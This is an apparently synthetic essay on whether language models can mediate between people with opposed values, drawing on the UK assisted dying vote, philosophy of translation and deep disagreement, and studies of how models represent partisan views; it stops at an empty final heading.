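# Can AI translate between people with opposed values? Summarisation and mediation in political dialogue

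## Disagreements about facts and disagreements about values

AI-mediated political dialogue uses language models to help people who disagree about politics understand one another or agree on a common position. A language model is an AI system trained on text to write, rewrite and summarise in ordinary language. How much it can help depends partly on what people disagree about. Neighbours arguing over whether a new road will cut traffic need different help from those arguing over whether the state may take a family's land to build it.

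A factual disagreement is a dispute that would end if both sides accepted the same evidence about how things are. A value disagreement would remain even if both sides accepted all the same facts. The two definitions supply a test: suppose the facts agreed, and see whether anyone still objects. People in the middle of an argument seldom apply it, and from outside, four different situations can look like the same quarrel:

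- The sides believe different things about the facts.
- One side, or both, has a mistaken idea of what the other side values.
- The sides hold the same values but weight them differently.
- The sides hold principles that exclude each other, so that no arrangement could satisfy both.

People who misperceive the other side's values are making a factual mistake about what somebody else cares about, but they feel that they are facing a clash of values. Differences in how much weight people give to values and clashes of principle are both true value disagreements. Bargaining can help with differences of weight because people can adjust a weight slightly, but they can't adjust an absolute prohibition in this way.

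### The arguments over assisted dying

On 11 September 2026 the British House of Commons rejected the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill by 286 votes to 270, according to the Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales* (2026). The House had passed an almost identical bill the year before by 23 votes. The bill would have let adults in England and Wales with fewer than six months to live apply for an assisted death, with approval required from two doctors and an expert panel. The government stayed neutral, so members voted by conscience rather than by party. The arguments included all four kinds of disagreement.

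Some of the dispute is about facts. Zubir Ahmed, a member of Parliament and a cancer surgeon, told the House that when he has to judge whether a patient has six months left he is "as often wrong as I am right". Researchers could check that by comparing doctors' predictions with the dates on which patients died. Opponents also feared that relatives or others would coerce vulnerable people. The experience of Australia, Belgium and Spain, where assisted dying is legal, is relevant here, though the evidence would be imperfect because pressure inside a family leaves few traces. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, note that factual disputes about the future effects of an action may be practically impossible to resolve. When opponents called the bill "unsafe", they combined an estimate of risk, which evidence can inform, with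 a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, which it cannot.

Each side may misunderstand what the other cares about. A supporter of the bill may suppose that religious opponents care about doctrine and not about pain. An opponent may suppose that supporters care only about the act of dying and have given up on the life that is left. Both would be wrong about at least some people. The Catholic Herald's *House of Commons rejects assisted suicide Bill* records that the Catholic bishops had raised worries about palliative care, the treatment of pain and distress in the dying. On the other side, the campaigner Michael Nugent (2026), in *UK End of Life Bill*, described how his wife, who was dying of cancer, made plans to end her life if she needed to. Her quality of life improved greatly once the plans were in place, and she died naturally. A faithful account of what each side cares about,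 from a source that both trust, would correct such mistakes, though it might not change any votes.

Two people can both want the dying to keep control of their lives and the frail to be protected from pressure, and still disagree about how much weight to give each aim. Under the bill, two doctors would have assessed each request at least seven days apart, a panel would have reviewed the case, and a reflection period of 14 days would normally have followed. A longer wait gives more time to notice coercion, but more of the people who qualify will die before it ends, in the suffering they had asked to avoid. No experiment can show how long the wait should be. Lyreskog and colleagues argue more generally that science cannot settle how to weigh liberty against well-being, though arguments from consistency and other kinds of practical reasoning can bear on it. Bargaining can also help, since an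 extra assessment might be enough to win a hesitant member's vote.

Archbishop Richard Moth, the leader of Catholics in England and Wales, called the assisted dying bill "wrong in principle". If he meant that literally, new evidence or stronger safeguards would not have changed his mind. Someone who believes that doctors must never help to end a life will not support the bill because the waiting period is longer or the prognosis more accurate. Statistics will not persuade a strict defender of autonomy either, who believes that the decision belongs to the dying person and that Parliament wrongs that person by refusing it. This disagreement would end only if one side changed its principles. A vote settles the law but not the disagreement, and after her defeat Lauren Edwards, who had brought the bill back to the Commons, promised that the cause would be "picked up again".

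Some words in the debate also mix facts and values. Edwards called the present law "too cruel", while Zhu (2026), in *Assisted dying bill's defeat is a victory for human dignity*, claimed dignity for the opponents; campaigners for assisted dying use the same word for their own cause. Philosophers call words like these thick concepts, because they describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls a law cruel is saying that it causes suffering and condemning it for doing so. A listener who agrees that it causes suffering may still reject the condemnation.

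One person's arguments can fall under several of the four headings. The Catholic bishops spoke of coercion as well as principle, so they would still be opposed even if perfect evidence showed that nobody would be coerced. A mediator who heard only the argument about coercion would look for data that couldn't settle the disagreement. Some changes of mind fit none of the headings. Janet Daby, who had backed the earlier bill, told the House that nightmares about death had prompted her to switch sides, because she had never been "entirely comfortable" with her former position.

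### Moral foundations and radical disagreement

Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists, is the best-known psychological account of why political camps weight values differently. It divides moral concern into several domains. Care covers the suffering of others, fairness covers cheating and unequal treatment, loyalty covers duties to one's group, authority covers respect for rank and tradition, and purity covers things that people find degrading or defiling. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* gives the main American finding, which is that liberals give more moral weight than conservatives to violations of care and fairness, and less to violations of loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals therefore accuse conservatives of lacking compassion for the vulnerable, while conservatives accuse liberals of lacking love and respect for the nation and its traditions.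 Of the four cases, the theory mostly concerns differences of weight. It describes averages, and liberals and conservatives often share a top value.

Some moral disputes are harder than a difference of weight would suggest. Lyreskog and colleagues call them radical moral disagreements, and their examples include the active ending of life, abortion, vaccination mandates and the return of museum artefacts. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, take over the concept, with its seven features, as the starting point for CONSIDER, a prototype AI tool for practising such disagreements. The features are these:

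- Collision: incompatible views meet where a community needs a single policy. Having no policy does not help, since the practice is then either allowed or forbidden by default.
- Intransigence: the disagreement persists among well-meaning people with plenty of time, and it often outlasts a democratic decision.
- Intensity: the views belong to people's identities, so that even a compromise can feel like a personal threat.
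- Polarisation: positions drift towards two opposite poles, often the more so the longer people debate.
- Censure: one or both sides try to stigmatise or silence the other.
- Social disruption: the conflict spreads from individuals to communities and institutions.
- Contested epistemologies: the sides disagree about evidence and expertise as well as values, and each distrusts the other's sources.

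Nearly all of these are matters of degree. A topic can be radical in one country and dull in another, and it need not be serious. Lyreskog and colleagues cite Jonathan Swift's war over which end of an egg to break, which seemed absurd to outsiders but worth dying for to those involved. Contested epistemologies are the hardest to fit into the sorting above. "The lockdowns were an overreaction" looks like a factual claim, but whether people accept it depends partly on how they rank freedom against public health, and on whom they believe about the disease. In such cases, offering agreed facts may fail before anyone discusses values.

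Hohnen-Ford and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the list than the original paper does. They hold that radical disagreements typically have no principled middle ground, because several coherent moral frameworks support opposite answers, and that expecting the parties to converge is therefore unrealistic and in many cases inappropriate. This seems right for Archbishop Moth and a strict defender of autonomy, but it goes too far as a description of everyone in such a dispute, since many people between the two poles can still change their minds. The Commons voted twice on nearly the same text, and a majority of 23 for the bill became a majority of 16 against it, with some members who had supported the bill switching sides.

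Affective polarisation is hostility towards people on the other political side, as distinct from distance between positions, which Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call issue polarisation. Democrats and Republicans have grown to dislike and distrust each other in recent decades, and *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* lists the effects: uncivil argument online, avoidance of opponents, refusal to cooperate, and discomfort at the prospect of listening to the other side. Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel (2025) observe in *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company* that partisans also tend to see their own side as moral and the other as immoral. The research that Hohnen-Ford and colleagues review traces the hostility more to group identity than to disagreement over policy. Hostility can therefore fall without any new agreement, or persist even as positions draw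 closer.

### How much of the division is misperception

Most of the survey evidence comes from the United States. Eight in ten adults there say that Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree even on basic facts, according to the Pew Research Center's *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts* (2025). Only 18% think that the two sides can agree on facts while differing on policy. Pew surveyed 9,482 people in March 2025, and the result has hardly changed since 2016. However, the survey measures what people think about other people's disagreements, which they often misjudge.

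The error can be large. For *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), researchers asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans to respond to six statements about buying environmentally friendly products, and then to guess a typical opponent's answers. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by 1.49 standard deviations, enough to mistake a moderately favourable group for a hostile one. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were off by only 0.24. This asymmetry comes from one topic, so it doesn't establish a general rule about the two parties. In the survey for *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), partisans on both sides estimated the other party's support for political violence and undemocratic practices on a scale from 0 to 100, and on average they overestimated it on every question. "Our perceived polarization far outstrips the actual polarization,"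 the psychologist Kristin Laurin told NPR in *Is America really that polarized?* (2026). Laurin thinks this is partly because people avoid talking politics for fear of conflict, and so never find out that they were wrong.

Some of the political division people perceive is real. The Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026) sorts the public into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions on government, economics, immigration and other topics. The groups don't match the parties neatly. The "Pragmatic and Polite Right" is 56% Republican or Republican-leaning and 37% Democratic or Democratic-leaning, and NPR reports that a mixed middle makes up about 60% of the electorate. Jocelyn Kiley, who leads Pew's politics research, nonetheless told NPR that the country is "highly polarized". Much of the long-term change seems to be sorting, in which moral views have come to track ideology more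 closely. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* finds less evidence that the general public's opinions have moved far apart. Liberals and conservatives have mostly moved in the same direction, though some studies suggest that politically active voters have become more polarised.

Other surveys have looked for agreement and found a lot of it. The Program for Public Consultation's *National Surveys Reveal Majorities of Republicans & Democrats Agree on 112 Key Policies* (2026) counts 112 policies that divide Congress but on which majorities of both parties agree. In PBS News' *Despite political divide, Americans often 'speak in one voice'* (2026), two researchers suggested that the division is based on politics, not policy. People also agree about political words. In More in Common's survey of more than 5,000 registered voters, *What Americans Think of Words like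 "Democracy" and "Authoritarianism" In These Times* (2026), "freedom" had a net approval of 87 points and "democracy" 63. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents even liked "social justice" and "patriotism".

One objection is that broad questions let people agree without choosing between values. Nearly every MP could have approved of compassion for the dying, yet the Commons split almost in half. When two voters both value freedom, one may mean freedom from the state and the other freedom from want, or they may mean the same thing but rank it differently against security. Liking the same word is therefore weak evidence that people share a value, and even weaker evidence that they rank values the same way. More in Common's own survey shows that people don't always connect a word with its definition. When respondents read a definition of authoritarianism and chose a label for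 it, 15% picked "authoritarianism" and 52% picked "abuse of power".

The objection has less force when the questions require people to weigh trade-offs. For *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, Voice of the People published surveys in the summer of 2026 of nearly 20,000 people in competitive states and congressional districts on how to keep Social Security, the public pension system, solvent. Majorities of both parties accepted higher payroll taxes, a gradual rise in the retirement age and lower benefits for the top earners. But pension disputes are about amounts, so one would expect compromise to be possible, and the result is weak evidence about abortion or assisted dying. Even with majorities in both parties, a large minority in each may object.

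No survey gives a single figure for how much political division rests on misperception, but the evidence supports a rough ordering. People are most clearly wrong about their opponents. Many policy disputes leave room for a deal once someone spells out the trade-offs. Clashes of principle are fewer than the public mood suggests, and better information will not remove them.

Researchers have used language models in these disputes in four main ways. Models condense what many people have said into a short summary. They reword messages in a calmer tone, or restate arguments in terms that the other side already accepts. They draft joint statements that a divided group might endorse. They also assist conversation, either by suggesting phrasings to people who are talking to an opponent or by playing the opponent.

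## What a translation between value frameworks must preserve

Summarising an opinion, restating an argument for the other side and drafting a joint statement all involve a kind of translation, even when everyone speaks English, because someone has to tell people with one value framework what people with another mean. A value framework is a person's or tradition's connected set of values, including which take priority and what they forbid. Several philosophers have doubted that such translation is possible, and their reasons are a good guide to what a bad translation leaves out.

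### Kuhn and MacIntyre on untranslatable languages

The doubt entered recent philosophy through the history of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that scientists from rival schools "talk through each other" because they disagree about what counts as a problem and what counts as a solution. Each theory roughly meets its own school's criteria but fails some of the rival school's. Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called such theories incommensurable, a word they took from mathematics. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) explained the claim by arguing that words like "force" and "mass" change their meaning from one theory to the next, so nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

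Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, later narrowed this to kind terms, roughly the nouns with which people sort things into types. Two kinds can't share members unless one is a subtype of the other. No dog is also a cat, for example. If two communities sort the same things differently, neither can simply borrow the other's noun, because the new kind would cut across kinds already in use. One of Kuhn's examples is the sentence "the cat sat on the mat". French speakers divide floor coverings into *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* and so on, so they can describe any particular cat on any particular mat, but no single French sentence covers exactly the same cases as the English one.

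People can still learn the other classification, as historians do when they read old texts. Kuhn writes that this process "produces bilinguals, not translators", and bilinguals must always remember which community they are addressing. *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* likewise distinguishes interpreting an older theory in a later language, which is possible and necessary, from translating it, which is neither.

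Kuhn counted social kinds among his kind terms, so the idea applies to politics at least in part. Supporters of the British assisted dying bill class the act as care at the end of life. The Catholic Herald called the same bill an "assisted suicide Bill", which classes the act as suicide. To someone who classes it that way, "she chose this form of care" sounds like a contradiction. Saying that a doctor supplies a lethal drug at a dying patient's request avoids both terms, but it leaves out what each side thinks matters most about the act.

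Kuhn answered the charge of relativism by pointing out that scientists share a dominant criterion, the ability to solve the puzzles nature presents. He conceded that his position would be relativistic if applied to culture. Voters who disagree about the value of a life share no equivalent criterion.

Alasdair MacIntyre developed a moral version of the problem in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). A tradition, in his sense, is a long-running enquiry with its own standards of good reasoning, such as the Aristotelian or the Augustinian. His argument depends on a distinction, set out by Cooper (2015) in *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry*, between knowing a second language and having a "second first language". Someone with a second language matches sentence with sentence, as if from a phrasebook, which is enough to get a taxi to a hotel. People acquire a second first language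 as children do, by living among its speakers, and understand it without translating. They also know how to "go on and go further", as MacIntyre puts it, which a phrasebook can't teach. They can see how a word extends to a case the phrasebook doesn't list, or recognise a new use as a good one.

MacIntyre concluded that the standards of good translation also belong to particular languages, so a mediator's rendering may satisfy the people who receive it but seem wrong to the people whose views it conveys. Cooper stresses that, for MacIntyre, traditions are untranslatable only at a given point in their history, until someone fluent in both traditions invents ways to say in one what people could previously say only in the other. MacIntyre's example is Thomas Aquinas, who did this for the Aristotelian and Augustinian philosophies. A mediator or an AI model attempts the same task on a smaller scale,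 often in an afternoon or a few hundred words.

### Fogelin on deep disagreement

Robert Fogelin's doubt is about argument more than language. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 2005; first published in 1985) starts with two people planning a shopping trip. One wants to buy the fish last; the other wants to leave the supermarket until last so the ice cream won't melt. They can argue because they share a great deal that neither mentions, such as knowledge of the local roads, a liking for fresh fish and a dislike of melted ice cream. Fogelin calls an exchange normal when the parties share this kind of background and ways of settling disputes. Without this background, he argues, they lack the conditions for arguing at all, though they may go on using the language of argument.

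A disagreement is deep, in Fogelin's sense, when it comes from a clash between framework propositions, the commitments that people take for granted in the rest of their reasoning. A heated or stubborn disagreement is not necessarily deep, and the parties to a deep one may be unbiased, consistent and well informed. They may agree about when a fetus's heart starts to beat and still disagree about abortion. In Fogelin's most detailed example, opponents of racial quotas say that quotas burden individuals who did no wrong and help individuals who suffered none. Defenders answer that the prejudice was directed at a group, so the group has the moral claim. Both sides can accept all the same statistics and still differ over whether groups can have moral claims at all, a question Fogelin admitted he saw no way to decide.

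Exposing the hidden commitment doesn't necessarily help resolve a disagreement. Fogelin found that the claim "the fetus is a person" rests on a whole system of belief and practice, which for some people includes revelation and an immortal soul. He also cautioned that deep disagreements need not be common. Someone who thinks it impious to conserve natural resources because the second coming is near may still be an expert on short-term leases.

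Other philosophers have resisted the conclusion. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Richard Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that deep disagreements can have a rational resolution, and part of the debate since has been about whether suspending judgement would count as one. It might for two philosophers, but a parliament has to vote, and if every member suspended judgement the existing law would stand. Wright separates two claims that Fogelin treated as one: that argument can't settle some disputes, and that nothing rational can. The first is much easier to defend. People sometimes change their framework for reasons, for example after nursing a dying parent, without having lost an argument. Even the first claim matters for translation, because if a word's meaning depends on a background that the hearer lacks, the translator has to supply some of that background along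 with the word.

### Davidson's reply

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1974) argued that talk of wholly different conceptual schemes makes no sense, and noted that defenders of the idea keep undermining it. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf said that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", but then explained Hopi sentences in English. Kuhn described the world before a scientific revolution in the language that came after it. We can say that two points of view differ only if we can describe both in common terms.

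To understand a speaker, an interpreter has to assume that the speaker is right about most things, an assumption philosophers call charity. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Either the friend has misjudged the boat or uses "yawl" for what others call a ketch. The words alone can't settle which, because working out what a speaker means depends on knowing what the speaker believes, and vice versa. An interpreter can separate the two only by assuming the speaker is mostly right and then treating the remaining mismatches as error or odd usage. Davidson argues that interpreters must do this, because otherwise they could not identify any beliefs to disagree with.

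Lecture notes from Georgetown University's *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* object that Davidson slides from "we would have no reason to think these people are speaking a language" to "they are not speaking one". The objection may leave room for a wholly alien conceptual scheme, but it has little bearing on British MPs, who plainly understand nearly everything their opponents say.

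Davidson's argument establishes that opponents can understand each other and that this requires broad background agreement, but not that they will agree on the point in dispute. He writes that "The method is not designed to eliminate disagreement, nor can it". People must agree on most matters, but the argument does not determine which ones. The two sides of the assisted dying debate can agree about hospitals, morphine, pain and grief and still disagree about whether a doctor may help a patient to die. Davidson also worked only with sentences that people hold true, and mentioned that a fuller theory would include other attitudes such as wishing. His reply therefore defeats the claim that opponents cannot understand each other at all, but does not affect Fogelin's quota case. It is also compatible with Kuhn's later position, since Davidson accepted that people can make sense of local failures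 of translation against a background of success.

A mediator who takes charity too far can also misread a speaker. An interpreter looking for maximum agreement might hear "this bill is wrong in principle" and decide that the speaker must mean "this bill is too risky", because both sides care about risk. This is like deciding that the friend meant "ketch" by "yawl", but in a case where the speaker meant what they said.

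### Thick concepts and the word "dignity"

Thick concepts such as "cruelty" and "dignity" make this mistake especially tempting. Bernard Williams gave the standard account of them in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Facts about the world guide how people apply these concepts, and applying one usually gives them a reason to act.

A thick concept is hard to paraphrase as a neutral description plus a pro or con attitude, though the philosopher R. M. Hare defended this kind of analysis. If "cruel" becomes "causes suffering, and I condemn that", the description picks out the wrong cases. Dentists cause suffering without cruelty, while a teacher who humiliates a child may be crueller than one who causes more pain. To know which acts are cruel, one has to grasp what people who use the word are objecting to. Williams, building on an argument of John McDowell's, held that an outsider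 with only the description would have no idea how to apply the word to new cases. But he also held that a sympathetic observer can grasp the evaluative interest through imagination, and so learn to use the word correctly without adopting the value.

People in the assisted dying debate use "dignity" in at least three ways. For many opponents, dignity is a worth that every human being has by being human. They believe that illness and dependence can't reduce this worth, and that ending a life because it has become hard to bear wrongly implies that they can. Many supporters mean a condition that a person can lose, through incontinence, confusion or complete reliance on others. Some supporters mean a competent adult's authority to have the final say over their own death, and consider it disrespectful to override that decision. In this third sense, as in the first, a sick person keeps their dignity,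 and it limits what others may do.

The three senses lead to different judgements about a man with advanced dementia who no longer recognises his children but is calm and free of pain. In the first sense, his dignity is untouched. In the second, he has lost much of it, even though he isn't suffering. In the third, the answer depends on what he decided while he still could. There may be no fact about whether these are three concepts or three opinions about one concept, since Davidson argued that no general principle forces the choice between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs. A translator still has to say which judgements go with which sense.

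A mediator who tries to avoid the problem by replacing "dignity" with a seemingly neutral word such as "wellbeing" loses part of the meaning. Wellbeing comes in amounts, so a loss in one place can be offset by a gain in another, whereas the first and third senses of dignity rule some acts out. Wellbeing also describes how a life goes for the person living it, while dignity concerns how others may treat that person, which is why people speak of an affront to the dignity of the dead. The word is also not neutral, because it belongs to the moral tradition that judges laws by how much good they do. Restating a clash of principle in that tradition's terms makes it look like a disagreement about amounts and invites a compromise that neither side asked for. The replacement distorts less when the parties are discussing amounts, such as how much distress a longer waiting period would cause.

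### Habermas's translation proviso

In essays from the 2000s, including "Religion in the Public Sphere", Jürgen Habermas proposed that citizens may argue in religious language in newspapers, meetings and campaigns, but that someone must translate their reasons into generally accessible language before these can count in parliaments, courts and government offices. He required translation because law binds everybody, so everybody should be able to assess its justification. John Rawls was stricter. He asked citizens who argue from religious doctrine on basic political questions to supply suitable public reasons in due course, whereas Habermas let them speak in purely religious terms outside those institutions.

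The main objection is that religious citizens have to translate their arguments and secular citizens do not. Believers who oppose assisted dying because they believe life is a gift from God have to restate that reason in secular terms, while a secular supporter can tell a committee "it is my life" without changing a word. Nicholas Wolterstorff and other critics added that some people's faith requires them to base their politics on it, so asking them for separate reasons asks them to split their political lives from their religious ones. Habermas accepted part of this and replied that secular citizens also have duties not to dismiss religious contributions in advance and to help find the translation. Secular citizens would then share the work, but the arguments would still be translated into the language they already speak.

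Habermas admired the translation of "made in the image of God" into the equal dignity of all human beings, but in a 2001 speech he also remarked that something was lost when sin became guilt. There is a similar loss in the assisted dying case if "life is a gift from God" becomes "every life has equal worth". Most of the moral tone survives, but the religious sentence also explained why the patient's consent makes no difference, since nobody may dispose of what they only hold in trust. The secular sentence doesn't explain this, and a supporter of the bill could agree with it.

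The proviso governs reasons that are supposed to justify a law to everyone, which is a narrower purpose than mediation. A mediator who only wants one side to understand the other can keep the reference to God and explain what follows from the belief.

### Four tests of a good translation

The arguments so far suggest four tests.

1. The speaker recognises it. MacIntyre's point that each tradition has its own standard of translation means that the receiving side can't be the only judge.
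2. The hearer can predict from it what the speaker would say about new cases. This is MacIntyre's ability to go on, and Williams's sympathetic observer has it.
3. It keeps what the value forbids and how firmly. The step from "dignity" to "wellbeing" fails here.
4. It does not imply that the hearer should agree. Davidson's argument gives understanding without agreement on the point in dispute, and a translation should promise no more.

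Suppose a Catholic opponent of the bill says that it "offends human dignity", and a mediator has to explain this to a supporter. "Opponents worry about the wellbeing of frail patients" is true of many opponents, but it fails the first three tests and suggests that better safeguards would satisfy them. "Opponents believe that every life has a worth that illness can't reduce, so that nobody may shorten it" is much closer, and the speaker might accept it at first, but it would lead the supporter to wrong predictions. Catholic teaching allows patients to refuse burdensome treatment, and allows doctors to give pain relief that may shorten life, provided that death is not the aim. A better version would be "Opponents believe that nobody may intentionally end an innocent life, even at that person's request", with the point about pain relief added. Adding "as anyone who has sat with the dying will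 know" would make it fail the fourth test.

A poor translation can pass each test. Repeating the speaker's own words passes the first but tells the hearer nothing new. Flattery also passes it, because people readily recognise themselves in a version that makes them sound wiser than they were. A few speakers also misunderstand their own reasons and would reject an accurate account.

A hearer can pass the second test by guessing from the speaker's party or religion, so the new cases have to be ones where a stereotype leads to the wrong prediction. The pain relief case does this for anyone who assumes that Catholics want life prolonged no matter what. Even a hearer who predicts correctly may still think the other side is mad. Some speakers also haven't made up their minds about the new case, and then the hearer should predict hesitation.

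The third test requires the translator to rely on what people say about how firm they are, which they may exaggerate, particularly before a negotiation. The test is also of little use for values that guide people without forbidding anything, such as loyalty to a home town.

The fourth test catches open advocacy better than it catches selective use of reasons. A text can recommend nothing and still push the hearer by giving one side's best reason and the other side's third best. The test also misses the opposite fault, where an account uses "they claim" and "they feel" so often that it encourages the hearer to disagree. We also can't tell whether a translation passes the test by checking whether hearers changed their views. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues observe that a person who goes from 7 to 4 on a scale of views about immigration after talking to an AI may have reconsidered, or may have got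 tired or deferred to a voice that sounded authoritative. A hearer might also change sides for a good reason that the translation made clear for the first time, in which case the translator would have done nothing wrong.

### The Ideological Turing Test

The best-known practical test of this kind of understanding comes from the economist Bryan Caplan. He proposed it in 2011 in response to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan modelled the test on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. A libertarian joins several real liberals in a chat room, liberal readers question them all for an hour, and the readers then vote on who is the impostor. The reverse test places a liberal among libertarians. Anyone who goes undetected has shown a command of the other side's views.

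The Ideological Turing Test covers the first of the four tests fairly well, since the judges are adherents. With open questioning it also covers much of the second, because a judge can ask about the morphine case. It covers the third only when somebody thinks to ask what the contestant would refuse no matter what was offered in return. It doesn't cover the fourth, because a contestant who is pretending to believe naturally speaks as an advocate.

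Another limit is that passing the test shows only that someone is bilingual, to use Kuhn's term, and not that they can translate. The contestant speaks to liberals as a liberal, and never has to explain liberalism to a libertarian in words a libertarian can follow. Someone could pass and be hopeless at that second task, just as many people who are fluent in two languages are poor interpreters. Judges also bring their own idea of a typical adherent, so an impostor who recites the usual lines may do better than a sincere believer with unusual reasons. This matters a good deal for language models, because the usual lines are the most frequent ones in the text they learn from.

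### Whether a translator needs commitments

A language model can write as a Catholic bishop, a libertarian or a trade unionist on request without living by any of those outlooks. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that this disqualifies models as partners in moral discussion. In Habermas's account of communication, which Monti uses, someone who makes a serious statement claims that it is true, appropriate by shared norms and sincerely meant, and others can challenge each claim. Monti holds that a model can't stand behind such claims, and so isn't a communicative agent, because it has no experience of the world, no social relationships as a peer and no inner states to be sincere about.

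Monti extends this to translation. Habermas thought that moving between evaluative languages takes reflexivity, the ability to look at one's own tradition from outside and relate it to another. A model has no tradition of its own to step back from, so on this view it can reproduce both languages but cannot relate them.

The argument is stronger for conversation than for translation. If translators had to hold the values they translate, nobody could translate between a strict defender of autonomy and a bishop, because nobody could consistently hold both sets of values. Historians explain Ptolemy's astronomy without believing that the planets circle the earth. Williams's observer learns to use a thick concept without adopting it, and Cooper suggests that people can inhabit several conceptual schemes in turn and to different degrees. A translator committed to one side also tends to want that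 side to come out better.

Even so, human interpreters are committed to getting the speaker right. A court interpreter who doesn't care about the verdict still cares about accuracy, can notice a mistake and has to answer for it. A model may not care about anything, but the first three tests apply to the translation and its effect on the hearer, so the results don't depend on what goes on inside the translator. A model translates well if speakers recognise its account and hearers can use it to predict the speakers' views on new cases, including awkward ones. Regularly turning prohibitions into preferences is bad translation, even when a sincere human does it. Whether models lack something they need to pass these tests is then a question for experiments.

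Monti also has a worry that does not depend on inner states, which is that developers and expert users can choose which values a model expresses, and an ordinary user can't argue with the choice. He notes that these values shift with the language of the prompt and with later training, and that some researchers describe a model as a superposition of cultural perspectives, with the context bringing out one or another. A biased human mediator affects one meeting, but a company that adjusted its model to write "wellbeing" wherever people had said "dignity" would alter thousands of conversations at once. The hearers couldn't check the wording against the original but the speakers could, so a mediator who uses a model should let the speakers read and reject its wording before the other side sees it.

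## How language models report and summarise other people's views

A model that mediates between two camps must first describe what each camp thinks, and the camp's own members are the obvious people to ask whether the description is accurate. Some researchers have asked them, while others have compared models with survey data or had one model grade another, which costs less but often gives a different answer.

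### Speaking for one side

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) adopts the Ideological Turing Test as a goal for the company's Claude models, meaning that Claude should be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. The evaluation in the document instead tested whether models treated opposing sides equally. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers showed equal depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A model that gave equally stale versions of both sides' arguments could score well, because the test didn't check whether conservatives or liberals recognised their views in the answers.

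Members of each side did judge the answers in a much larger study. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers about 20 disputed policies, from abortion to school vouchers. Some of the answers, all written by GPT 5.4, argued for only one side. Readers did not know which model wrote an answer or what instructions it followed. They rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. People on the side that an answer argued for gave it about 0.75 on average, equivalent to "agree". Conservatives rated the conservative answers almost exactly as highly as liberals rated the liberal ones.

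This is decent evidence that a recent model can argue either side's case acceptably. But approval is a looser standard than recognition. Readers may approve of an argument because they agree with its conclusion, even if it isn't their own reason for holding that view.

GPT-4, an older model, did worse at sounding like a party member. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write as a Democrat or a Republican without naming the party, and showed the messages to 4,955 Americans. Readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time. The test was partly unfair because GPT-4 had to argue both for and against deportations, vaccine mandates and the claim that elections are rigged. A reader of a "Republican" message against deportations may reasonably guess that a Democrat wrote it.

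Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may also have had the parties' beliefs wrong on some issues, and that training on human feedback may have pushed it towards the most common view in each party. If so, it would have written as the same typical Republican each time, though Republicans differ a good deal among themselves. Its answers can match the average Republican view but misrepresent most individuals, so a Democrat who learned about Republicans from them would often mispredict what a particular Republican thinks.

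In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) gave models a moral foundations questionnaire, on which people rate statements such as "Loyalty to one's group is more important than individual concerns" from 1 to 6. They compared the results with answers from volunteers in a study published in 2009, including 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives. The models' answers moved closer to those of real liberals when they answered as liberals, but further from those of real conservatives when they answered as conservatives. Adding a persona, built from demographic details that surveys associate with one side, made the match worse still, and on authority and purity the personas' answers differed from those of every human group in the data. Some of the mismatch may come from changes in conservatives since the 2009 study.

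The two results are compatible, even allowing for the different models. Writing a case that conservatives will accept requires conservative arguments, which are plentiful in models' training text, but answering the questionnaire correctly requires knowing how much weight conservatives give each value. A mediator needs to know this too, because these priorities determine which compromises people will accept.

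Developers could save a lot of money if models could stand in for the members who judge such accounts. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared people's accuracy ratings of news headlines with ratings from models playing the same people. GPT 5.2 reproduced 86% of the difference between people's ratings of headlines that suited their politics and headlines that did not. Google's Gemma showed a weaker version of this pattern, and Llama did not show it.

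A model that reproduces partisan differences correctly may still misjudge how people respond to changes in wording. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used AI to replace loaded language in left-leaning news articles and tested the results on conservative readers. They found the new versions no less biased and no more trustworthy than the originals. Simulated conservatives, created by giving the model o3-mini the real readers' demographic and political profiles, responded to the changes on every measure. Testing only on the simulated readers would therefore have wrongly suggested that the tool worked.

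### The models' own lean

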